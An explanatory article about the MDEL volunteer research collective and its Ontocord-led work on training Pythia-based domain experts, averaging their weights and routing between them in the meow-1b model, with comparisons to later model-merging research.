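# Multi-Domain Expert Learning (MDEL), the volunteer AI research collective coordinated by Ontocord.ai

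## What MDEL set out to do and who took part

Multi-Domain Expert Learning (MDEL, also written M\*DEL) was an open research collaboration on language models, AI systems that generate text by predicting it piece by piece. Volunteers from universities and companies trained small models, each on one kind of text, such as scientific papers or patents, and combined them. The startup Ontocord.AI coordinated the work. Mishra, Nakamura and colleagues wrote in a blog post about the group's later model, Aurora-M, that they "began this journey in Spring 2023", but they gave no exact date or founding event.

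A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and the models in this story have between about a hundred million and fifteen billion of them. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a text of $T$ tokens is the average penalty for the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came:

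$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Perplexity is $e^L$. A perplexity of 14 roughly means that the model's uncertainty is equal to that of an even choice among 14 tokens, so lower is better. A domain is a body of text of one kind, such as court opinions or computer code.

### Copy, train apart, combine

Developers usually train a large model on many graphics processors (GPUs) at once. The GPUs have to exchange results after every update to keep their parameters the same, which requires fast links between machines. *Branch-Train-Merge* (Li, Gururangan and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method that needs far less communication between GPUs.

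The method starts with a seed model trained in the ordinary way on mixed text. It copies this model once per domain (the "branch" step) and trains each copy further on its own domain, with no communication between the copies. Each finished copy is an expert, and "merge" only means adding it to the collection. To cover a new domain later, the method starts a new expert from a weighted average of the existing ones and trains it on that domain. To drop a domain, it removes that domain's expert, although traces of the domain can remain if the seed model was also trained on that text.

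One way to use the collection is ensembling, which means running the experts side by side and mixing their predictions. With $n$ experts, and $D$ for the unknown domain of the text,

$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, D=j)\; p(D=j \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, D=j)$ is expert $j$'s prediction, and $p(D=j \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that the text belongs to domain $j$. Li and colleagues calculate that probability with Bayes' rule, so an expert that predicted the preceding text well gets more weight. Often only a few experts get much weight, and the others can stay switched off. Choosing which expert handles an input is called routing.

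Ensembling several experts takes more compute than running one model. Weight averaging avoids this by merging the experts into a single model, parameter by parameter: $\theta = \sum_i w_i \theta_i$, where the weights $w_i$ add up to one. If all the $w_i$ are equal, this is the plain mean.

In the main experiment Li and colleagues trained eight experts of 1.3 billion parameters each and compared them with one ordinary 1.3-billion-parameter model that got the same total number of training updates. Half of the experts' budget went into the seed model. Averaged over the eight training domains and eight further domains held back for testing, the ensemble reached a perplexity of 14.6 and the ordinary model 16.3. The comparison is even on training compute but not on size, since the eight experts together hold 10.4 billion parameters. The results on the training domains alone separate the ways of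 combining them:

| Model (1.3 billion parameters, or built from experts of that size) | Perplexity on the eight training domains |
|---|---|
| One ordinary model | 14.2 |
| Ensemble of the eight experts | 13.0 |
| Weighted average, weights fitted to the target domain | 13.4 |
| The one expert judged best for the target domain | 13.8 |
| Plain mean of the eight experts | 18.0 |
| Ensemble of eight models trained on random splits of the data | 17.4 |

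The random-split ensemble has as many parameters as the ensemble of experts but does much worse, which is good evidence that the experts do better because they specialize. The averaging results are more mixed. A plain mean of all eight experts did worse than a model trained without branching. The average that did well used a different mixture for each target domain, and Li and colleagues needed a sample of text from that domain to set the weights, so the 13.4 is not the result of a single general-purpose model.

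How well averaging works also depends heavily on the experts' starting weights. When the experts started from the same random weights instead of a partly trained model, their average had a perplexity in the thousands. MDEL avoided this problem by starting its experts from Pythia, an existing open model.

In a larger trial, Li and colleagues trained 64 experts on 64 domains, with four GPUs per expert. Training the ensemble took 2,565 GPU-hours in total, and it performed about as well as a 1.3-billion-parameter model that took 6,144 GPU-hours.

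All of this assumes that each document's domain is known. In March 2023, about when MDEL began, Gururangan, Li and colleagues (2023) removed that requirement in *Scaling Expert Language Models with Unsupervised Domain Discovery*. They turned each document into a list of numbers based on its vocabulary, used a clustering algorithm to sort the documents into groups of equal size, and trained one expert per group. To generate text, they weighted each expert by how close the current passage was to the centre of that expert's cluster. Equal-sized clusters worked as well as human-made labels, and random clusters did clearly worse.

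Gururangan and colleagues trained 128 experts on 168 billion tokens with only eight GPUs running at a time. In another comparison, they kept only a few 1.3-billion-parameter experts active for each prediction (5.2 billion parameters in total) and matched the perplexity of an ordinary 6.7-billion-parameter model using 29% of the training compute. They did not average the experts' weights, because their mixture of experts changes with every passage and an average has to be fixed in advance.

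This approach suits volunteers with scattered computers because only the GPUs training the same expert need to communicate. Experts can train at different times, or one after another on the same machine, and a breakdown delays only one expert. Li and colleagues never needed more than 16 GPUs at once for the branched part of their main experiments, compared with 128 for their largest ordinary model. They also hoped that groups with unequal resources would pool their experts into "community-authored" models, an arrangement similar to MDEL.

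It is less clear whether the paper prompted the project. The two use matching vocabulary. GridRepublic, a distributed-computing organization that took part, defines M\*DEL in a guide for people training experts as branching from a base model, training the branch on domain data, and letting "routing logic" activate the resulting expert. However, the README for MDEL's shared code cites only one work, the paper on the Pile, the open text collection from which the group took its domains.

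In *HDEE*, Ersoy, Kolehmainen and Andrade (2025) objected that earlier studies of independent experts had treated all domains alike.

### Ontocord and the volunteers

Huu Nguyen, the co-founder of Ontocord.AI, is the most visible person in MDEL's public record. A biography at PLI, a provider of legal training, describes Nguyen as a former partner in a large law firm with a background in technology transactions and patents. It describes Ontocord as a startup for responsible AI. The group's shared code is in Nguyen's GitHub account. Nguyen also announced the Aurora-M models, under the user name huu-ontocord, and is one of four people whom the Aurora-M paper credits with "equal mentoring".

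Ontocord took an active part in the work. Mishra and colleagues credit the preview release of Aurora-M jointly to Ontocord.AI and "the MDEL open source community", and give an Ontocord address for questions. On the *About Us* page of the later Aurora-M2 website (2025), the members call themselves "volunteer researchers" in an effort "led by OntocordAI". At least one Aurora-M author, Clive, lists a past job as a research engineer at Ontocord.

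The README suggests how the volunteers could divide the work. A contributor picked one part of the Pile, ran a script to turn it into a dataset, and uploaded the dataset to the group's account on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. The same person or another could then name that dataset in the training script and start a run. The finished expert was meant to go to the same account. Other scripts merged any list of experts and measured a model's perplexity. The volunteers did not need to be online at the same time. The README does not explain who decided which experts to train, or where the volunteers discussed it.

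The models were also public, under a permissive licence. The file history of one, *expert-github*, includes uploads made during training, with notes such as "Training in progress, step 500". It has two contributors, one of them a bot that added a copy of the model in another file format.

GridRepublic's guide describes a later version of the same arrangement, with Aurora-M as the starting model. The trainer rents one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory from the cloud company RunPod, downloads settings from GitHub, supplies domain text and starts the run. Jason Stillerman, another Aurora-M author, had posted the settings. They train a LoRA, which is a small set of additional weights, whereas each of Li and colleagues' experts was a full copy of the model. GridRepublic wrote in an older version of the guide that M\*DEL did not depend on any particular base model or computing service.

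Nguyen's announcement calls Aurora-M "Inspired by BigScience", the open research workshop that built the multilingual model BLOOM. This is weak evidence about why anyone started MDEL, which began a year before Aurora-M was announced in 2024. But Clive, who took part in MDEL, had worked for BigScience and on the evaluation of BLOOM.

### Two lists of names

The fullest lists of participants come from Aurora-M. Mishra and colleagues' blog post has 54 entries, but Arnav Dantuluri seems to appear twice, with and without a middle name, which would leave 53 people. *AURORA-M* (Nakamura, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) has 45 authors. The two lists share 43 names.

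Ten contributors appear only in the blog post: Dung Nguyen, Nam Pham, Peter Szemraj, Erik Orth, Ray Tam, Robin Graham, Yu Hou, Yuchen Lu and two who used pseudonyms, TeH_Venom and KoboldHenk. Roberto Navigli and Virendra Mehta appear only in the paper. Neither source explains the differences.

Nakamura and colleagues list 34 affiliations. The universities include the Institute of Science Tokyo, Sapienza University of Rome, ETH Zurich, the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and the University of Turku. Other affiliations include research institutes such as Mila in Quebec and the Allen Institute for AI, and companies such as Chegg, Babelscape and RunPod. Eleven authors give no affiliation. Of the four mentors, Nguyen and Victor May were at Ontocord (May was also at Chegg), Sampo Pyysalo was at Turku and Matthew Blumberg was at GridRepublic. According to Project Catalyst, a funding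 programme for the Cardano blockchain, Blumberg had spent 15 years on network computing and large-scale collaboration.

In the headline of an article on an earlier version of the paper, the trade site Synced described "33 Prestigious Institutions" as uniting behind Aurora-M. But an author's affiliation doesn't show that the employer took part, and Mishra and colleagues mention only "volunteers from academia and industry". There is better evidence of help from a few institutions: Ontocord led the project, GridRepublic published its guide, and CSC, the Finnish computing centre, provided time on its LUMI supercomputer for Aurora-M.

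Aurora-M's author lists are good evidence of who contributed to that model, but only weak evidence of who belonged to MDEL in 2023. Someone could have trained an expert model in the first months and left, or joined later to work only on Aurora-M.

### Dates and changes of name

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2022 | Li and colleagues publish the branch-train-merge method |
| March 2023 | Gururangan and colleagues publish the version with automatic clusters |
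| Spring 2023 | MDEL begins, by its members' account |
| 24 January 2024 | Ontocord.AI and the MDEL community release a preview of Aurora-M |
| Spring 2024 | Nguyen announces the Aurora-M models and the paper |
| January 2025 | The group puts up its page for a successor project, Aurora-M2 |
| 2025 | The Aurora-M paper appears in the industry track of COLING, a computational linguistics conference |

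The paper's 2024 title presented Aurora-M as the first open multilingual model "Red-teamed according to the U.S. Executive Order". Red-teaming means testing a model with inputs meant to draw out harmful or faulty answers. Nakamura, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Aurora-M*, changed the title for the conference to the plainer "Open Source Continual Pre-training for Multilingual Language and Code".

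The "L" in MDEL at first stood for "Layers". The README is titled "Multi-Domain Expert Learning", but its example commands point to a Hugging Face account called "Multi-Domain-Expert-Layers". The account was later renamed Multi-Domain-Expert-Learning, and in November 2024 its model pages were labeled "Ontocord's M\*DEL". By then the account also held at least one set of files from the new model, *Aurora-iter_0020000*, so the old name stayed in use for a time alongside the new work.

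In April 2025, Huu Nguyen's Hugging Face profile still listed "Ontocord's M\*DEL" and "Aurora-M" as separate organizations. By September, the old expert models were labeled "Aurora-M/MDEL", though their addresses stayed the same. The successor's name also reflects the original idea. On the Aurora-M2 page, the members explain the "m" as multimodal, multilingual, multidomain mixture-of-experts models. Five of the ten people on that page's team list, including Nguyen and May, also co-wrote the Aurora-M paper.

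## Training domain experts from Pythia

MDEL had its first experts by 3 May 2023, when it updated two merged models on its Hugging Face account, Multi-Domain-Expert-Learning. One combined an arXiv expert with a patent expert, and the other an arXiv expert with a GitHub expert. Each single-domain expert started as a copy of Pythia-1B deduplicated, a model with about one billion parameters from the research group EleutherAI.

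### From the Pile to an expert

The Pile contains 825 gibibytes of English text in 22 parts. Contributors who followed MDEL's README built their datasets from one slice of it, shard 1. Every document in the Pile is already labeled with the part it came from, so contributors did not have to identify the domains themselves.

The dataset script is named *create_domain_pile_mix.sh*, which suggests that it mixed the chosen domain with general text from the Pile. The README gives no proportions or reason, but a mix would make sense as a guard against catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on new data. The README's example perplexity test also hints at a mix, because it tests the arXiv expert on a part of the arXiv dataset named "validation_domain", a name that would hardly be needed if all the validation text came from the domain.

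The training script needs an account with Weights & Biases, a web service that logs the progress of training runs. The model card for Multi-Domain-Expert-Learning's *expert-pubmed_central* links to a log in Ontocord's account there, so the company seems to have kept at least some of the training records.

The user cabbage972 uploaded the arXiv expert to Multi-Domain-Expert-Learning as a 4.11-gigabyte weights file. The GitHub expert's file there is the same size. A billion parameters at four bytes each take up about that much space, so each file holds a complete model that runs without a separate copy of Pythia.

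### Settings and scores

MDEL trained experts this way on at least five of the Pile's 22 parts: arXiv, GitHub, FreeLaw, PubMed Central and USPTO Backgrounds, which consists of background sections from US patents. The training software generated the experts' model cards, which give the training settings and the results but have only the placeholder "More information needed" under headings such as "Intended uses & limitations".

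The main settings were the same for all five. Eight GPUs each processed one sequence of text at a time and added up the results of eight sequences before updating the model, so each update used $8 \times 1 \times 8 = 64$ sequences. Each run ended after 1,000 updates, or steps. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, started at 0.0001 and fell linearly towards zero.

This is very little training. The cards don't give the length of the sequences, but Pythia-1B can take in at most 2,048 tokens at once. An expert therefore trained on at most

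$$1{,}000 \times 64 \times 2{,}048 \approx 131 \text{ million tokens}$$

Each expert's extra training came to less than 0.05% of the roughly 300 billion tokens Pythia had trained on. In the main branch-train-merge experiments, by contrast, half of the experts' training budget went into the branches. The MDEL runs ended after 2% to 4% of a pass through their datasets, so the volunteers had enough text to train for much longer.

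The software measured each expert's loss and accuracy on validation text every 200 steps. Accuracy is the share of tokens for which the model's top guess was right. The figures below come from the model cards for the arXiv expert, the PubMed Central expert and *expert-freelaw*, and from Multi-Domain-Expert-Learning's cards for the GitHub expert and *expert-uspto*. The perplexities are calculated from the losses.

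| Expert | Loss at step 200 | Loss at step 1,000 | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (scientific papers) | 1.9087 | 1.8797 | 6.74 to 6.55 | 58.1% to 58.5% |
| GitHub (computer code) | 1.8278 | 1.8041 | 6.22 to 6.07 | 62.1% to 62.6% |
| FreeLaw (court opinions) | 2.0728 | 2.0413 | 7.95 to 7.70 | 55.9% to 56.4% |
| PubMed Central (biomedical papers) | 2.0533 | 2.0227 | 7.79 to 7.56 | 57.2% to 57.7% |
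| USPTO (patent backgrounds) | 2.2464 | 2.2220 | 9.45 to 9.23 | 53.3% to 53.6% |

Perplexity fell by 2.3% to 3.1% over these 800 steps. The improvement was small but steady, with every expert's loss falling at every check. Differences between rows are weak evidence of which expert is better, because some kinds of text are easier to predict than others.

The biggest gap in these results is the lack of a score for Pythia before the extra training, so the cards don't show how much each expert gained in total. A good part of the change may have come before the first check, when the learning rate was highest. If the rate fell evenly from the first step, the first 200 steps account for $1 - 0.8^2 = 36\%$ of the sum of all learning rates. The loss could also have risen at first, as it sometimes does when training restarts with a fresh optimizer (the procedure that turns errors into updates). The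 total gain would then be smaller than the table suggests, or there might be none. The README's perplexity script accepts the name of any model, so running it on the original Pythia would have given the baseline.

It is also unclear what text the validation scores cover. If the software used a mix of domain text and general text, each score combines the expert's progress in its domain with any change elsewhere. The GitHub card gives some reason to suspect that its training and validation texts differed. The validation loss was already 0.10 above the training loss at step 200, and the gap stayed about that large or larger. The expert had gone through less than 1% of its dataset by step 200, so memorization is an unlikely cause.

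### Five layers out of sixteen

The PubMed Central expert's card is titled "layer_9,10,11,12,13". Pythia-1B processes text in 16 layers, each working on the output of the one before. The title suggests that the volunteers updated only five of these layers and froze the rest of the model, leaving its other parameters unchanged.

Other names fit this reading. The log for the PubMed Central run belongs to a project with "layer-test" in its name, and the collective first called itself Multi-Domain Expert *Layers*. But the README doesn't mention freezing or explain how to choose layers, and the other four cards have ordinary titles such as "expert-freelaw". All five experts plausibly used the same layers, since their settings match, but this is an inference. Pythia and the experts are public, so comparing their parameters would provide a direct check, because any layer that a run froze should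 be identical in Pythia and the resulting expert.

The savings would be considerable. According to the configuration file for the GitHub expert in Multi-Domain-Expert-Learning, the model represents each token inside its layers with $d = 2{,}048$ numbers. Each layer has about $4d^2$ parameters for attention, which combines information from different tokens, and $8d^2$ for a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Leaving out a few small terms, that makes

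$$12d^2 = 12 \times 2{,}048^2 \approx 50.3 \text{ million parameters}$$

Five layers have about 252 million parameters, a quarter of the model's 1.01 billion.

Freezing layers saves memory because the optimizer stores data only for the parameters it updates. For each of these, Adam, the optimizer MDEL used, needs a gradient (the direction in which to change the parameter) and two running averages. At four bytes per number, these take about 12 gigabytes on each GPU to train the full model and 3 gigabytes to train five layers, assuming every GPU keeps its own copy. The model's weights take another 4 gigabytes either way.

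It also saves computation, though less than the parameter count suggests. Text still has to pass forward through all 16 layers, and the error signal has to travel back from the output through the frozen top layers before it can stop at the lowest layer being trained. MosaicML's *Layer Freezing* describes the benefit as "saving the cost of backpropagating to and updating frozen modules".

For a rough estimate, suppose that the forward pass, the backward error signal and the gradients for a layer's own parameters each take one unit of compute per layer. Full training then takes $16 \times 3 = 48$ units. If layers are numbered from zero, as in the Hugging Face software, training layers 9 to 13 takes 16 units for the forward pass, about 7 for the error signal and 5 for the gradients. The total of 28 units is around 40% less than for full training.

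However, an expert with fewer trainable parameters has less room to adapt. MosaicML labels its own version of the technique "Decreased Accuracy" and "Increased GPU Throughput", although that version freezes early layers gradually during training and is listed under computer vision. Neither the README nor the cards explain why the volunteers picked layers 9 to 13 or how those layers compared with others.

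A second card with the same title, *layer_9,10,11,12,13*, documents a shorter test on ELI5, a dataset of questions and plain-language answers. This run used software for AMD graphics processors, while the five domain experts used software for Nvidia's. Validation loss fell from 4.3850 at step 200 to 2.4496 at step 500, the end of the run, and accuracy rose from 14% to 50%. A model that starts from Pythia should not do as badly on ordinary English as this one did at step 200, so something probably went wrong early in the run. The improvement is therefore poor evidence that training these five layers works well.

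### Training again on familiar text

EleutherAI created the Pile for training language models and trained Pythia on it. MDEL therefore trained its experts on kinds of text that their seed model, Pythia, had already been trained on, and very likely on the same documents.

Ecosyste.ms' *Pythia*, a directory page that reproduces the models' documentation, lists 299.9 billion training tokens for each model and 207 billion tokens in the deduplicated Pile. The seed model had therefore trained on the whole deduplicated collection once and almost half of it again. Deduplication removes a document only when a near copy remains, so if shard 1 came from the Pile's training portion, Pythia had already trained on practically every document in the shard, or on a near copy.

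This limits what the experts could learn. The FreeLaw expert, for instance, probably saw no court opinion that was new to Pythia. It could still get better at predicting court opinions, because Pythia had to model 22 kinds of text, while the expert could specialize in one. Such an improvement would be little evidence that the method can teach a model new material. If the validation text also came from shard 1, the scores don't measure how well the experts handle documents that Pythia had never seen.

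Another group ran into the same problem with biomedical text. Its working notes, *1B New BioMed Benchmarks*, compare Pythia-1B before and after further training on papers and abstracts from PubMed, and they include the baseline that MDEL's cards lack:

| Test | Pythia-1B | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity per word, PubMed Central | 23.6 | 19.6 |
| Perplexity per word, PubMed abstracts | 22.5 | 22.1 |
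| Accuracy on HeadQA, a set of medical questions | 28.9% | 28.4% |

These perplexities are per word and MDEL's are per token, so they can't be compared directly. Still, the 17% drop in perplexity on PubMed Central shows that a model can get much better at predicting text it has already seen. The HeadQA score fell slightly, within the margin of error. One possible reason, given in the notes, is that the model had already seen the PubMed text twice, so the text may not have contained enough new information. MDEL's cards report only loss and next-token accuracy, which don't show whether its experts became more useful for work in their domains.

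### Instruction experts and an all-domains model

The Multi-Domain-Expert-Learning account also has experts that don't correspond to a single part of the Pile. The user P1ayer-1 uploaded one of them, *expert-min-pile-instruct-0.1*, which, judging by its name, was trained on instructions and responses. It trained for much longer than the domain experts. Its results file lists 192,539 training examples and almost six passes through them, and the speed figures imply about 12,000 steps of 96 examples.

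The scores in that file are inconsistent. The validation accuracy is 1.0, which would mean the model's top guess was right for every token tested. But the validation loss is 5.04, a perplexity of about 155, which means the model typically gave the correct token a probability below 1%. The training loss was only 0.27. The most likely explanation is a fault in the evaluation, and neither validation score is a usable measure of quality. P1ayer-1 later uploaded a new version, Multi-Domain-Expert-Learning's *expert-min-pile-instruct-v1.1*.

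Another upload, Multi-Domain-Expert-Learning's *all_layers_all_domains*, looks like a comparison model. The user who uploaded it, jordiclive, is presumably the Clive who had worked at Ontocord. The name suggests a single model trained on all the domains together, with no frozen layers. MDEL needed a model like this to test whether separate experts did better than one model given the same data and the same amount of training.

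The all-domains model has no validation score to compare with the experts' results. The arXiv expert has a file of training results, a file of evaluation results and a larger file that combines them. The all-domains model has no evaluation file, and its combined file is the same size as its training file, 195 bytes, so the run apparently recorded only training figures.

If the experts did train only five layers, the comparison would be hard to interpret even with a score. The all-domains model would differ from them in both the range of its training data and the number of layers it updated, and either difference could explain a better or worse result. Separating the two effects would require at least one more model, trained on all domains but updating only the same five layers as the experts.

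## Merging the experts and switching between them

MDEL's volunteers combined their experts in two ways. They averaged whole experts into one model, and they built a model that swaps out two of its layers depending on the prompt.

### Why averaging can work

In an equal average of models A and B, every parameter $\theta_j$ takes the mean of its two values:

$$\theta_j = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\theta_j^{A} + \theta_j^{B}\right)$$

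Presenters at a 2025 tutorial at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, expected people to react to this idea by thinking, "That doesn't sound right." The doubt is reasonable, because a network multiplies many of its parameters together, and the product of two averages is not the average of two products.

A toy model that takes a number $x$ and returns $abx$, where $a$ and $b$ are its parameters, shows when this matters. Suppose the seed model has $a = 2$ and $b = 2$, so it returns $4x$. Training moves one expert to $(2.2,\ 2)$, which returns $4.4x$, and another to $(2,\ 1.8)$, which returns $3.6x$. Averaging their parameters gives $(2.1,\ 1.9)$, which returns $3.99x$, almost exactly the average of their outputs, $4x$.

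Two models that trained separately might end up far apart, at $(1,\ 4)$ and $(4,\ 1)$. Both return $4x$, but their average, $(2.5,\ 2.5)$, returns $6.25x$. Large networks have the same problem, since two of them can store the same ability in different places.

For experts with a common seed $\theta_0$, each expert is the seed plus some change $\delta_i$, and the average of $n$ experts is

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i$$

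Averaging the experts' parameters comes close to averaging their predictions only when training has changed those parameters slightly, because the model's output then shifts roughly in proportion to the changes. A common starting point is therefore not enough. In the original branch-train-merge experiments, experts that started from the same random weights drifted so far apart that their average was useless.

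The formula also shows that averaging loses some of the experts' training even when nothing breaks. An average of five experts keeps only a fifth of what each one learned, and changes in opposite directions cancel out.

MDEL's experts were probably easy to average because they all started from Pythia and trained for only 1,000 steps, and any layers the volunteers froze would be identical in every expert. But an expert that barely differs from Pythia also adds little to a merged model.

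### Two experts at a time

The two merged models from 3 May 2023, arXiv-GitHub and arXiv-USPTO, are the simplest case, since each is an equal average of two experts. Both were uploaded by the user TehVenom, presumably the "TeH_Venom" whom the Aurora-M blog post lists as a contributor. Each weights file is 2.09 gigabytes, about half the size of a single expert's, because it stores each parameter in two bytes instead of four.

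TehVenom called the method "naive weight averaging" and noted on both model cards that the merge had "yet to be evaluated". Neither card includes a perplexity score.

The test would have been easy to run with MDEL's own perplexity script. For the arXiv-GitHub merge, it would have meant measuring the perplexity of four models (the merge, its two parents and the original Pythia) on both arXiv text and GitHub code. If the merge came close to each parent in that parent's domain, and Pythia did clearly worse, then the merge would have kept most of what the two experts had learned.

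### meow-1b

MDEL's most ambitious combination of its Pythia experts was meow-1b, which has both averaged layers and a router. Its first weights went online on 13 May 2023, according to the file history of *riverbed* (2023), a repository in Ontocord's account. The model was then called "MDEL-theblackcat-chat-5-experts", and Ontocord renamed it meow_1b on the model card on 11 June. Ontocord uploaded the files in Multi-Domain-Expert-Learning's *meow-1b* repository in early 2024.

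The model was almost certainly first published in the repository now called *riverbed*. A test log on an early version of the model card includes an identifier for the model files, a8a5b15, which also appears in *riverbed*'s history for 14 May 2023. Ontocord deleted the weights there in early 2024, about when it uploaded them to the new address. So meow-1b came ten days after the pairwise merges, and the 2024 upload only moved it.

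The volunteers list six parent models on the card. Five are the domain experts for arXiv, GitHub, FreeLaw, USPTO and PubMed Central. The sixth is a version of Pythia-1B that the user theblackcat102 had trained for chat. All six have the same seed, which averaging requires.

The card describes the result as an average, but the build script did not give every parent an equal share. For the general-purpose blend, its last step combined three sets of parameters in proportions of 60%, 30% and 10%, with the patent expert supplying the 10%. The script also made a separate blend for each domain:

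$$\theta_{\text{domain}} = 0.6\,\theta_{\text{expert}} + 0.4\,\theta_{\text{chat}}$$

The model can load these mixtures on demand. The chat model's share was presumably meant to let the expert respond to requests, since the domain experts had only learned to continue documents.

The script applied these blends only to layers 9 and 10. A comment beside the code lists "9,10,11,12,13", which suggests that the experts were trained on those five layers. If all five had changed by similar amounts, switching to an expert brought in 60% of its changes to two of the five layers, or about 24% of its total changes. The rest of the network stayed the same whichever expert was active.

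Swapping two layers does save a lot of space. A pair of layers has about 101 million parameters, a tenth of the full model. The model keeps seven pairs: one for each of five domains, one general-purpose blend and one from the chat model. One pair is always in use inside the network, which leaves six spares:

$$1.01 + 6 \times 0.101 \approx 1.62 \text{ billion parameters}$$

At two bytes each, that comes to about 3.23 gigabytes, which matches the size of the weights file in Multi-Domain-Expert-Learning's repository. Seven complete models would need about 14 gigabytes.

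### How the router chooses

A small classifier, built with the open-source library fastText, reads the prompt and predicts which of the Pile's 22 parts it most resembles. It also returns a confidence score between 0 and 1. By the end of 14 May 2023 the volunteers had settled on these rules:

| Predicted part of the Pile | Confidence | Layers 9 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One with an expert, such as GitHub or FreeLaw | Above 0.8 | That expert's blend |
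| One with an expert | Above 0.6, up to 0.8 | General-purpose blend |
| One with an expert | 0.6 or lower | Chat model |
| One without an expert, such as Wikipedia | Any | Chat model |

This is much simpler than the ensembles in the branch-train-merge work, which recalculate each expert's share as the text goes on. The meow-1b router chooses once, before the model generates any text. If a user submits several prompts together, the router uses only the first, a shortcut labelled a "hack" in a code comment.

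Earlier the same day, the rules had sent every uncertain or general prompt to the general-purpose blend of averaged layers. The volunteers then made the chat model's layers the fallback, which left the blend with only a narrow band of prompts. They gave no reason for the change, and their example doesn't make one obvious. Asked when Abraham Lincoln was born, the blend did not answer and recommended a book, while the chat layers, used after the change, responded that Lincoln's parents had died in a plane crash.

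The volunteers also admit on the card that they used two different PubMed experts by mistake. They averaged the PubMed Central expert, trained on full biomedical papers, into the model, but made the PubMed Abstracts expert available for switching. The routing code sends any prompt with either PubMed label to the abstracts expert, so the medical examples on the card show that expert's behavior, not that of the PubMed Central expert in the list of parents.

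### What switching changed

The card compares the routed experts with the chat model on the same prompts. One prompt asks for a medical journal article about ovarian cancer. The chat model produced only a placeholder for a web link. With the PubMed layers, the model produced the same placeholder followed by a paragraph of explanation, so switching did change the output. But the paragraph is about endometrial cancer, which affects the womb, and wrongly calls it a benign tumor. It also reads like a casual web forum answer, not a journal article.

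For a patent on "shoes made of water", the router picked the patent expert, which described a waterproof shoe with a rubber-like coating. The expert arguably did worse than the chat model, whose answer was shorter but closer to the language of a real patent, using "wherein" to introduce the shoe's layers of material.

An earlier test, which the volunteers later removed from the card, is more informative because it ran the same two prompts through all seven pairs of layers. When asked directly to write a patent about an electric toothbrush, the patent expert gave rambling safety tips, including a warning that plastic toothbrushes can cause burns. When the prompt opened with the patent heading "Field of the Invention", both the patent expert and the chat layers continued in a patent-like style, so the wording of the prompt mattered more here than the choice of expert.

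Each of these examples is a single sample, and the software picks words partly at random. Over three days the card showed three different answers to a request for code that sorts a list, two of them gibberish. The chat model used for comparison may also have been partly merged. Choosing the "original chat" option changes only layers 9 and 10, so if the volunteers had averaged the other 14 layers as well, those layers would have stayed averaged.

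The examples show that a classifier could select an expert, that the program could swap in its layers without further training, and that the resulting model still wrote mostly readable English. The volunteers claimed little more than this. They warn on the card that meow-1b is "not an optimal chatbot and was designed to show expertise swapping".

Two tests would help show whether switching made the model better. The first would measure perplexity on each domain's text with the right expert, a wrong expert and the chat layers. If the right expert did not give the lowest perplexity, the routing would have no purpose. The second would check how often the classifier picks the right domain for ordinary requests. The card's prompts are easy to classify because they contain phrases such as "court case" and "medical journal article".

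### A larger merge with scores

The account also has an undated merge with benchmark results, *scorpius_16b*. It combines 80% of StarChat, a chat model, with 20% of WizardCoder, a programming model. Other groups trained these two models, which both descend from the open code model StarCoder and so also share an ancestor. Ontocord describes the merge as a tool for research on merging and routing.

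The merged model solved 36.6% of a set of Python problems on the first attempt. Ontocord tested it on 10% of the questions in ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. It got 41.0% right, which corresponds to 48 correct answers out of 117. The standard error was 4.6 percentage points, so the true score could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 50%.

These results show that averaging two 15-billion-parameter models produced a working model. It is unclear whether merging helped, because Ontocord gives no scores for StarChat or WizardCoder on the same questions.

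### Later evidence on merging

Researchers have since run the comparisons that MDEL did not. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* tested four merging methods, including plain averaging, on models with 1 billion to 64 billion parameters and up to eight experts. Merging worked better with larger models and with stronger seed models. Merging eight large experts often produced a model that did better on unfamiliar tasks than one trained on all the experts' tasks together. MDEL's experts had 1 billion parameters, the smallest and least favorable size in the study.

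A 2025 study of 10,506 merged models reached a similar conclusion about size and added a rule for the number of experts. In simplified form, the loss of a merged model with $N$ parameters and $k$ experts is roughly

$$L(N,k) \approx F(N) + \frac{A(N)}{k}$$

Here $F(N)$ is a floor that merging more experts can't get below, and $A(N)$ sets how much adding experts can help. Both shrink as the model grows. Going from one expert to three removes two thirds of the second term, while going from six to nine removes only another eighteenth of its one-expert value. By this rule, a group with MDEL's resources would soon have gained more from a larger seed model than from more experts.

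The same study compared merging experts with training one model on all the domains together. For a 72-billion-parameter model covering nine domains, merging took 0.63 to 0.82 GPU-hours, depending on the method, while joint training took about 1,300. The merged models performed nearly as well as the jointly trained one. The merging figures are too low to include training the nine experts, so the full saving applies only to a group that already has them, as MDEL did.

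Averaging did better here than in the original branch-train-merge work, where a plain mean of eight experts did worse than an ordinary model. One likely reason is that those experts had moved further from their seed, since the later studies mostly merged models after comparatively little fine-tuning.

Projects like MDEL face a trade-off in how long to train each expert. More training on one domain makes a better specialist, but it also tends to move the expert's parameters further from those of the others, which makes the models harder to merge. *Are We Merging the Right Models* varied the length of training while holding the merging methods fixed, and found that the choice of method depended closely on how long the experts had trained. MDEL's light training suited plain averaging, but experts trained for a full pass through the data might have needed a different method.

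Two systems from 2025 avoid the conflict by leaving the experts' parameters separate. Branch-Train-Stitch, like MDEL, starts by training copies of one seed model on different domains. It then freezes the seed and the experts and adds small "stitch" layers between them, which learn to pass information from the experts to the seed model. Only these layers need training on a mix of all the domains. Developers can remove an expert or add one with a little more training. The combined model did better across a range of tasks than the merging methods its developers compared it with.

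FlexOlmo, from the Allen Institute for AI, is for organizations that want to contribute to a model without sharing their data. Each contributor trains an expert to work with a frozen copy of the same public model. A router then combines the experts token by token, without joint training on everyone's data. The largest version has 37 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active at a time. Adding the contributors' experts improved on the public model's performance across 31 tasks by an average of 41% in relative terms, and FlexOlmo beat earlier merging methods by an average of 10.1%.

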